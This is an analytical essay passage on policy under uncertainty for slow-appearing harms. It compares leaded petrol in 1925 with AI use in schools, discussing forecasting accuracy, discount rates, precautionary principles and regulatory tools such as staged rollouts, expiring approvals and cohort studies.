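Suppose expanding a technology brings a benefit of 10 whether or not it is harmful, and a loss of 60 if it is. Expansion makes sense only if the chance of harm is below one in six. If that chance starts at 30%, a clean trial lowers it enough only if the trial had more than about a 53% chance of detecting the harm. If the harm takes 20 years to appear, a two-year trial might have only a 10% chance of detecting it. A clean result would then lower the chance of harm only to 28%, and expanding would lose 6.7 on average.

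Long latency therefore weakens the case for "try it and see". A limited trial still beats immediate wide use, by 4 to 2, but only because it limits the damage. The 27 months of leaded petrol sales that reassured Hayhurst in 1925 were a similar trial, but without the limits. Tracking an early-warning indicator, such as lead in the blood, can raise d without making the trial longer.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

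Delay can do permanent damage too. A patient who dies before regulators approve a drug gains nothing from the later approval, and a child who leaves school during a ban on AI cannot go back for the lessons a good AI tutor might have given. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for example when it makes firms buy equipment with only one use.

Nuclear power is a good example of how caution can lead to deaths. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal power stations caused 13,200 early deaths in 2010, more than three times the total projected from the Chernobyl accident. A country that rejects reactors and burns coal instead may cause more permanent harm than it prevents.

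The calculation above can account for this. If wide use yielded 20 in the first period instead of 10, adopting the technology at once would be worth 12, slightly more than the trial. Option value is therefore a reason to compare what each choice makes permanent, but it does not always favour waiting. Economists have shown that the argument can fail when the decision is how much to build rather than whether to build.

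### Choosing what is cheap to correct

Collingridge responded to the control dilemma by proposing to prefer technologies whose mistakes are inexpensive to correct, rather than rely on accurate forecasts. In *The Social Control of Technology*, he asked how much it costs to watch for a mistake, how much damage it does before anyone notices, and how long and expensive the correction is. Many small power stations do better by these measures than a few huge ones that take ten years to build, because planners can change course after the first few. Parson similarly argues that regulations made under uncertainty should be easy to tighten or loosen.

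The most flexible choice is often not the most efficient. Flexibility also works poorly when a mistake stays hidden for decades, even if correcting it would be cheap. When harms are slow to appear, it therefore makes sense to protect whatever would take longest to rebuild.

For thinking skills, this means keeping some unaided practice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that European and American aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights but do not specifically require manual practice between annual checks. In simulations by Park and colleagues, reserving 20% of tasks for people working without AI preserved 92% more skill than having no such rule, though the exact figure depends on their model. If AI halves the time each task takes, doing a fifth of the tasks unaided adds 20% to the total working time compared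 with using AI for all of them.

That may be too much for some employers, though schools exist to provide practice. A school that still teaches and tests writing without AI can change its chatbot policy within a term, but one that has let its writing teachers go would first have to find new ones.

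## How well forecasters see decades ahead

Keeping a fifth of all tasks free of AI is worthwhile only if people who rely on AI would otherwise suffer some lasting loss. Anyone who recommends it is therefore forecasting how a technology will affect people over decades. Yandell Henderson made such a forecast about leaded petrol in 1925 and was right, while official estimates of future ozone loss swung widely within eight years. A few famous cases can't show how often such forecasts succeed, because people tend to pick the ones that suit their argument. A fairer test would apply the same scoring rule to many forecasts written down in advance.

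### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead from specialists and well-educated generalists. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the 25 years had passed.

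The team used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores:

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not

The table gives average scores for the 25-year forecasts. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that did change. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

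| Topic | Specialists | Generalists | Always predicting no change | Knowing the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons clearly better than generalists did. They had given countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years an average 72% chance of doing so, compared with 52% from generalists. Specialist knowledge gave no advantage in forecasting border changes, and both groups had, on average, thought the changes that occurred less likely than not.

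This is good evidence that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but the sample is small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, accepts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for the difference. Building a bomb requires a fairly well-defined set of means and motives, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. AI's social effects are probably more like border changes, since families, schools and employers can respond in different ways. They are also harder to score than border changes, which are easy to observe. To tell whether AI has weakened people's reasoning, researchers must estimate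 how well those people would have reasoned without it.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a larger record for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and concluded that little can be learned from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate those would have to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a confident mistake looks the same as a tentative one. Few exercises compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending a trend, which would have shown how hard the questions were. Organisers seldom planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

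Muehlhauser also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study of 769 old forecasts from 16 reports. Mullins managed to check 435 of them, and about 35% of those came true close enough to the predicted date. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion, but nearly all the expert-opinion forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

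In Mullins's study, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as those for 10 years (34%), but the longer forecasts were judged more leniently. Mullins usually allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a 10-year forecast could miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the study's comparison with random guessing.

The study covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources, but not how people think or what they value. Albright (2002) reports that about 80% of a set of 1967 forecasts about computers and communications proved correct, compared with less than half in other fields, because those technologies were already steadily improving and getting cheaper. Those forecasts concerned what machines would do. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* argues that futurists show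 little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences of technology, though this is only an impression from reading many old predictions.

### Scoring a forecast before it comes due

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a researcher who makes a 30-year forecast at 35 learns the result at 65, too late to improve the method or help the children concerned. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of skill, since forecasters who gave the event a 60% chance and a 90% chance will both seem right if it happens.

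Organisers could instead score forecasters on outcomes that will be known within a year or two, such as the AI indicators listed earlier, and give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who do well. Tetlock's results give this some support, because the specialists who were more accurate about nuclear weapons at five years also lost accuracy more slowly after that. But short-term scores don't always favour one side of a disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran a larger tournament that asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The two groups disagreed widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that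 they did equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so these scores gave no reason to trust either group more.

An indicator can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1920s, a forecaster judged on how many passers-by leaded petrol would visibly poison would have scored very well by predicting none, even though the lead was harming people in less visible ways.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else does. A school board might ask what reading scores will be in 2030 if New York keeps its moratorium on AI, and what they will be if it doesn't. The two forecasts would be more useful than a single one, but only one of the conditions will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. A gap between the forecasts would also not necessarily be an effect of the moratorium, because falling scores might lead the city to change its policy. Assigning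 schools to different rules by lottery would solve both problems.

AI systems could make it practical to ask thousands of such questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. Success in a summer tournament is also weak evidence that bots can forecast well on questions that take 20 years to answer.

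One method scores forecasters without waiting for the outcome, by rewarding them for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. If they all work independently, the truth may be the easiest answer to agree on. But forecasters can also score well by guessing the conventional view. In 1960, this method would probably have rewarded a panel of experts on lead for agreeing with Kehoe and penalized Patterson.

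Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misread. Suppose everyone on a panel thinks slow AI progress has a 60% chance. If the organisers ask which outcome is most likely, everyone will choose slow progress. The correct prediction for the share of the panel choosing it is 100%, even though each member thinks its chance is 60%. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its AI panel, contained an error about a question framed this way. The institute corrected the error after readers pointed it out.

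Averaging many people's forecasts is a simple way to improve them. In Tetlock's data, it helped most with forecasts made 25 years ahead, perhaps because long-range guesses contain more random error. However, averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares.

### Taking a claim apart

The forecast "AI will weaken a generation's reasoning" is too vague to score. A more specific version is that Americans born in 2016 will, at age 25, do worse on a supervised reasoning test than they would have without AI. Whether this happens depends on five things, each easier to study than the whole question. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

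| Part | Question | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What share of them regularly hand reasoning tasks to AI? | 0.5 | 0.33–0.75 |
| Effect per person | How far behind does this leave them at the end of school, in standard deviations? | 0.3 | 0.15–0.6 |
| Persistence | How much of that gap remains at 25? | 0.4 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Adaptation | How much remains after people find other ways to practise? | 0.7 | 0.5–0.98 |
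| Policy response | How much remains after schools change their rules? | 0.8 | 0.64–1 |

Multiplying the best guesses gives

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.034

standard deviations, or about half a point on an IQ scale. That is a tenth of the loss that Needleman and Gee attribute to high lead exposure.

If every part is at the bottom of its range, the loss is 0.05 points, and if every part is at the top it is 5.3, about as bad as lead. All five guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. Let k be the top of each range divided by its best guess, which gives 1.5, 2, 2, 1.4 and 1.25. If the errors are independent, the whole estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of roughly

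K = exp √(sum of (ln k)²) = 3.1

This gives a loss of between 0.16 and 1.6 points. The top of the range is ten times the bottom, even though no part of the estimate was uncertain by more than a factor of two either way.

About three quarters of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from how large the effect on each person is and how long it lasts. Finding out whether losses last would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than a better guess about school policy would.

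The errors may not be independent, though, because more capable AI could increase both exposure and the effect on each person. That would widen the range towards 5.3 points. The calculation also assumes that AI does harm. In some classroom trials, explanations from AI helped students learn, so a forecaster should also state the chance that the overall effect is zero or beneficial.

Time adds a complication to the policy estimate, because rules lapse. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

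1 − (1 − f)^T

If a school system has a 5% chance each year of dropping its limits on AI, it has a 54% chance of doing so within 15 years. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up, and Tetlock's forecasters generally raised their estimates too little as the period got longer.

Breaking a forecast into parts also shows where people disagree. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years, though they had almost opposite views of the country. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving but, if it did, only a 20% chance of building one.

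### What expert panels expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest regular survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at solving problems, making difficult decisions, thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 73% of the experts and 49% of the public expected people to get better at solving problems. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58% and 37%. But 68% of the experts and 67% of the public expected people to get worse at forming relationships.

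The answers on problem-solving are hard to interpret because someone who solves more problems with AI may solve fewer without it. Respondents also had to predict a direction rather than a size or a probability, so nobody could give their answers a Brier score even in 2046.

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, an anonymous multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements. They invited 203 European specialists in mid-2024, and 29 took part, hardly any of them from industry. Participants rated how likely and how desirable various predictions were, including one that the EU would set up new ways for the public to take part in governing AI, such as citizens' panels. They tended to think that the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. This is a useful warning for anyone estimating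 the policy response, though 29 volunteers cannot represent European experts in general.

For *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, one chapter of a larger report, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future told hundreds of experts that AI was likely to play "a much more significant role" in people's lives and asked them "what cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities must we cultivate" to be resilient. The chapter's 15 essays mostly warn that people will hand over their thinking to AI because it is convenient. Because a question about resilience invites warnings, the essays are more useful as a source of ideas to test than as evidence of what experts expect. One such idea comes from the futurist Jamais Cascio, who thinks people are more likely to escape the harms of today's AI through better AI than through a change in human nature.

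### If AI changes faster than the forecast

All the numbers in the worked example are based on tools roughly like today's. But Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

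The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, estimates that effective computing power, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would increase ten-billionfold in ten years, but if the true rate were fivefold a year, the total would be only about a thousandth as large. The report acknowledges that, with growth like this, an average forecast may not be very informative for decision-makers.

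If Hassabis is right, a child who is ten today will finish school with tools that no researcher has yet tested. Exposure would probably rise, but the effect on each person could improve or worsen. AI might become an excellent tutor, or employers might stop paying for unaided reasoning, leaving people with less reason to practise it. Separate forecasts for a world with AGI and a world without it would be better than one combined forecast. If the expected loss were 0.5 points without AGI and 3 points with it, and both worlds were equally likely, the combined forecast would be 1.75 points, which is not the expected loss in either world.

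The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI to arrive much later. Their median forecast gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, put the date at 2050. Under the demanding definition they used, a system would have to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Legg's "Minimal AGI" may be easier to meet, so the dates are not directly comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organisations may take decades to adopt even a very capable system.

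Recent results favour the faster forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18. The institute's own survey shows the same tendency to underestimate progress. Its experts' median guess was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

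Multiplying Hassabis's estimate of two to three years by the same factor of up to three gives a date between 2028 and 2035, well before 2050. This conclusion is based on a record of only eighteen months, and progress could slow.

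## Deciding before the harm is proved

A school board must choose next year's policy on AI before it knows which forecast of AGI is right. Its choice will depend partly on the rule it follows when evidence is incomplete. It could take precautions against a possible harm, weigh expected harms against benefits, or allow the technology on terms that produce better evidence.

Two cases can test these rules. In May 1925, officials knew that lead was a cumulative poison but had hardly measured it in the streets. In 2026, school boards have short experiments suggesting that pupils learn less when they copy a chatbot's answers, and others suggesting that its explanations help them learn.

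### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This is a weak form of precaution because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action.

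Some laws let governments act before harm is proved. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, point out that the European Union's treaty lets a member state set its own stricter rules on the basis of scientific evidence, even if that evidence falls short of proof. American law lets regulators restrict a fuel additive if they can reasonably expect its emissions to endanger public health.

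Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that the proposer, rather than the public, should have to prove that the activity is safe. Drug regulators apply a similar rule to new medicines, though few trials last long enough to reveal harms that develop slowly.

In 1925 the weak form would have supported independent research and a serious trial of alcohol blends. It would not clearly have justified a ban, because people disagreed about the cost of alcohol. The strong form would have kept leaded petrol off sale until Ethyl proved it safe, as Hamilton and Henderson wanted. But putting the burden of proof on the promoter gives little protection if the promoter also designs and interprets the studies. Ethyl and GM paid for the research for 40 years, and Kehoe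 used it to argue that lead was harmless.

For AI in schools, the weak form supports easy measures such as regular work and tests without AI. A strict version of the strong form would ban chatbots until researchers had followed children from their first lessons to the end of school, about 12 years.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on AI might deny a struggling pupil a good tutor, and nobody can prove that denying it is harmless. A ban on lead in gasoline in 1925 might have caused refiners to use more benzene, which causes cancer. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

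The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard of evidence that justifies a measure must not also condemn it. Efficiency means that, among consistent measures, officials should prefer those that cost less.

Suppose a school board acts against any serious harm that has a plausible mechanism and some experimental support. Heavy copying from chatbots might meet that standard. But if the board also counts the loss of good explanations as a serious harm, a total ban on chatbots meets that standard too, so the ban fails the test of consistency. Requiring some unaided work each week passes the test, because nobody has comparable evidence that this does serious harm. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would probably have passed as well, provided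 refiners did not switch to something equally dangerous, because more expensive petrol and weaker engines are drawbacks but not irreversible damage.

Steel answers Sunstein's objection but leaves officials to choose the standard of evidence. If officials in 1925 had required measured evidence of harm to the public, leaded petrol would have stayed on sale.

The European Environment Agency argues that precaution is the safer mistake, because officials can lift a precaution if research exposes a false alarm, but they cannot undo irreversible damage. In the meantime, society loses only the technology's benefits. When a harm would be slow to appear, however, society may lose those benefits for a very long time. The Agency warned about mobile phones in 2007, and the review that found no link with brain tumours came out in 2024. Using hands-free sets for those seventeen years would have been a small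 inconvenience, but going without mobile phones would have been a great loss. The argument therefore justifies mild precautions much better than burdensome ones.

### What a harm in 50 years is worth today

Cost-benefit analysis tells officials to choose the option whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. To compare effects at different times, economists mark down later ones by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At a rate r, a harm of H in t years counts today as

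H / (1 + r)^t

| Discount rate | Present value of a harm of 1 million in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 475,000 |
| 3% | 228,000 |
| 7% | 34,000 |

A harm 50 years away gets about 14 times as much weight at a discount rate of 1.5% a year as at 7%. In 2003, the US government told its agencies to use both 3% and 7%.

Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928:

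r = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts merely because it comes later, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used roughly 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, also writing on climate, used about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. A harm of 1 million in 50 years counts as 499,000 today at Stern's rate and 69,000 at Nordhaus's.

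The growth term assumes that the people harmed will be richer than people today, but in the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they would be poorer. If their consumption shrank by 1% a year, the discount rate would be −0.9% with Stern's other numbers, and the same harm would count as about 1.6 million.

The discount rate matters for lead because a child poisoned at two loses earnings decades later. Andersen and Clubb put the loss at 2% to 3% of lifetime income for each IQ point. Suppose a child will start work in 20 years and earn 30,000 a year for 40 years, and that losing one point reduces those earnings by 2.5%. The undiscounted loss is 30,000. Discounted at 1.4% a year, it is about 17,500, and at 10% it is 1,200.

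Andersen and Clubb's middle estimate, also at 1.4%, is €1.50 of damage per gram of lead emitted in towns. Petrol typically contained a gram of lead per litre until the 1970s, and at that level they calculate a yearly loss of 4% to 6% of national income in EU countries. That is probably too high, since some of the petrol was burned outside towns. But the loss was still so large that an economist who knew its size in 1925 would probably have rejected leaded petrol at any of these rates. The difficulty was that the harm was unknown, and analysts tend to count an unknown harm as zero.

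### The 1985 analysis of leaded petrol

By 1985 economists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had much better data. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) analysed a rule that cut the lead limit in leaded petrol from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon by January 1986. Their estimates for 1986 follow.

| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
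|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure, including heart attacks, strokes and deaths | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |

Drivers' savings alone would have justified the rule. The blood pressure estimate depended on two very recent studies, so the EPA did not rely on it in setting the limit. Without that estimate, the net benefit was still $1.3 billion.

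The children's figure left out most of what people now regard as the main harm. Schwartz and colleagues counted $900 of medical care and $2,600 of remedial teaching for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. They put no price on lasting damage to health or intelligence. They also counted nothing for children already below 25, though they expected the rule to bring 1.7 million children below 15. (Andersen and Clubb's account implies that the American analysis priced lost IQ, but its summary shows that it did not.)

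The EPA reviewed 15 of its own economic analyses and found that they had led to stronger regulation as often as to the weaker regulation that environmentalists often fear. The recommendation on lead produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion. However, the lead analysis came 60 years after the first national conference on leaded petrol. By then, researchers had national surveys of lead in people's blood and refiners had substitutes. The case shows that cost-benefit analysis can justify regulating a slow harm once scientists have measured it.

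Nobody has made such an estimate for AI in schools. The worked example in the previous section gave a loss of about half an IQ point, but it used invented numbers. For the imaginary worker above, that loss would cost 15,000 without discounting and 600 at a 10% discount rate. Both figures also assume that employers will keep paying for unaided reasoning.

### Losses without a price

Losses of culture and autonomy are harder to price than lost earnings. Nobody buys or sells a country's variety of stories, so economists would have to ask people what they would pay to keep it. Andersen and Clubb describe the trouble with asking parents what they would pay to protect their children from lead, since few understood the problem well enough to give a meaningful price.

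The answers also depend on how economists ask the question. The American students asked about TikTok, for example, wanted to be paid to quit by themselves but would have paid to have everyone at their college quit together. A technology can also change the preferences economists are trying to measure. Someone who has always written with AI may put no value on writing without it, which could mean that nothing was lost or that the loss is so complete that they don't notice it.

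Political influence is also hard to price. A poor person might sell a vote for less than a rich person would, but democracies do not conclude that the poor person's vote matters less. Analysts can at least list such effects in units other than money, as Schwartz and colleagues did when they listed the number of children above each blood lead level. A school board could report both the money it saves and the hours of unaided writing that pupils lose.

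### Tools for adapting, and how they have fared

The remaining approach is to allow a technology on terms that produce evidence, and to decide in advance what evidence would change those terms.

Mexico used a staged rollout in 1998 for Progresa, which paid poor mothers to keep their children in school. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random started first, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. School enrolment rose in the first group, and this evidence helped the programme survive a change of government. But once every village had joined, researchers could only compare villages that had taken part for different lengths of time. The gap between stages would have to last years to reveal a slow harm.

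Comparison groups are hard to maintain for generations. In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay, while nearby Muskegon was supposed to go without as a comparison. The early results looked so good that Muskegon added fluoride in 1951. A similar trial in New York State lasted its full ten years because the comparison town, Kingston, continued without added fluoride.

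Long cohort studies can reveal harms that nobody had in mind when they started. The US government began following residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1948 to learn about heart disease. In 1985 Schwartz and colleagues used the results to estimate how many heart attacks and deaths would be prevented by reducing lead exposure. Public funding keeps such studies independent of industry, but it does not guarantee that they will finish. The more ambitious National Children's Study was meant to follow 100,000 American children from before birth to age 21, but its government sponsor cancelled it in 2014, after spending more than $1 billion, because of doubts about its design and management.

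An approval that expires makes the seller return with new evidence. The EU normally approves a pesticide's active ingredient for ten years initially. The weedkiller glyphosate's approval was due to run out in 2022, but regulators had not finished their review, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year. In 2023 it renewed the approval for another ten years. An expiry date therefore works only if the regulator has enough staff to meet it. The European specialists surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues similarly agreed that keeping AI law up to date will depend more on enforcement than on the law's technical details.

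A temporary halt can also come with conditions for lifting it. In the 1970s, scientists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They assessed the danger, then resumed the work under stricter laboratory rules. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson attributes the control they achieved partly to public funding and a small, close research community, though he admits that the good outcome may have been luck.

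Bonds make a company set money aside before it can do damage. Since 1977 American coal companies have had to guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine. Some states accepted a company's own promise instead of cash or insurance, and those promises looked doubtful when several large coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond for AI would also be difficult because an inspector can see whether a hillside has been restored, but not whether a generation reasons as well as it would have without AI.

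Liability makes companies pay after the harm. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits, and the trust that took over its claims has paid most victims only a small share of their claims' value. When an illness takes decades to appear, the company may no longer exist by the time the victims fall ill. In October 2026 a Democrat in the US House of Representatives proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That could help after a sudden injury, but a pupil who never learned to write well would struggle to prove that a particular chatbot was responsible.

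These tools could have worked together in 1925. New York City had already banned leaded petrol, so it could have served as a comparison city while others sold the fuel under a five-year permit. If Ethyl had made the $36 million a year that Midgley foresaw, a 1% levy would have given independent scientists $360,000 a year. They might not have found the effect on intelligence, and the crude chemistry of the time might have missed a small rise in lead. But they would have had a chance to see lead building up in people, which Kehoe's comparison hid.

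A school board could do the same with AI by approving a tool for three years, keeping some schools without it for comparison, and ending the approval unless independent tests show that pupils can still work unaided. Three years would be long enough to detect a learning gap that lasts through the summer, but not one that appears only when the pupils are 30.

### What AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to long-term monitoring. Article 72 requires companies to collect data on how high-risk systems perform "throughout their lifetime", to check that the systems still comply with the Act. A program that marked essays accurately for ten years could therefore pass every check even if pupils' writing got steadily worse.

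In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The changes to the Act's first 43 articles, which include the bans and the main duties for high-risk systems, add no duty to follow users over years. They require companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

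American rules focus on sudden and severe harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would also have to be imminent. Leaded petrol did far more damage than the bill's threshold, but regulators applying a similar imminence test would not have blocked it.

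Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). None of the five principles, as Stanton reports them, requires tracking effects on people over years.

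Slower progress would give researchers more time to study a tool before its successor replaced it. But Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which is less than a school term.

These rules and proposals include testing, incident reporting and some monitoring after release, but not the preserved comparison groups or independent cohort studies that slow harms require. School districts have come closer. New York's one-year moratorium has an end date, but its expiry lifts a restriction rather than ending a permission, and the city has promised only a limited evaluation.

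A cheap first step would be to add detailed questions about AI to existing cohort studies. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study enrolled nearly 12,000 American children aged 9 and 10 between 2016 and 2018 and has tested them repeatedly since. It therefore has a baseline from before ChatGPT, which no new study can obtain.

### People who cannot vote yet

Leaded petrol gave drivers cheap, powerful cars in 1925, and those drivers could vote. The children it would harm most were not born until the late 1960s. Politicians who restrict a popular technology lose votes at the next election, while the people they protect may never know they were in danger.

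A discount rate includes a judgement about how much future people count. If δ is 1%, a person's welfare 70 years from now counts half as much as the same welfare today. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later welfare only because it comes later. Kenneth Arrow and other economists objected that counting all generations equally could require each one to make enormous sacrifices for its many successors. Stern set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive.

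A better reason to discount money is that it can be invested. If a society invests 228,000 at 3%, it will have 1 million in 50 years, enough to compensate people for a harm of that size. But this is fair to the victims only if somebody makes the investment and pays them. Nobody set aside the profits of leaded petrol for children who had not been born, and money could not have restored what those children lost.

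Precaution can burden people alive now, including the poor. Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal* found that low-income families with cars, and Hispanic and some other minority families, were more likely than average to own vehicles that needed leaded petrol, so the cut in lead would cost them comparatively more. Poor children in cities also tended to have the most lead in their bodies, so some of the same families stood to gain the most. A school ban on AI tutors could likewise disadvantage poor children, because rich parents can pay for human tutors. A government can reduce this unfairness by compensating those who lose out, for example by paying for extra teaching where it restricts AI.

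Some countries have appointed an official to represent future generations. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could comment on bills, but it let the post lapse after one five-year term. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who advises public bodies and can review their decisions but not overrule them. Such an office can draw attention to long-term harms, but today's voters and politicians can ignore or abolish it.

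AI in schools is a somewhat easier case than leaded petrol, because most of the children at risk are alive and have parents who vote. The effects on culture and institutions would fall more on people not yet born, who will not remember what came before. They would gain most if today's schools keep comparison groups and records of what pupils could do without AI.
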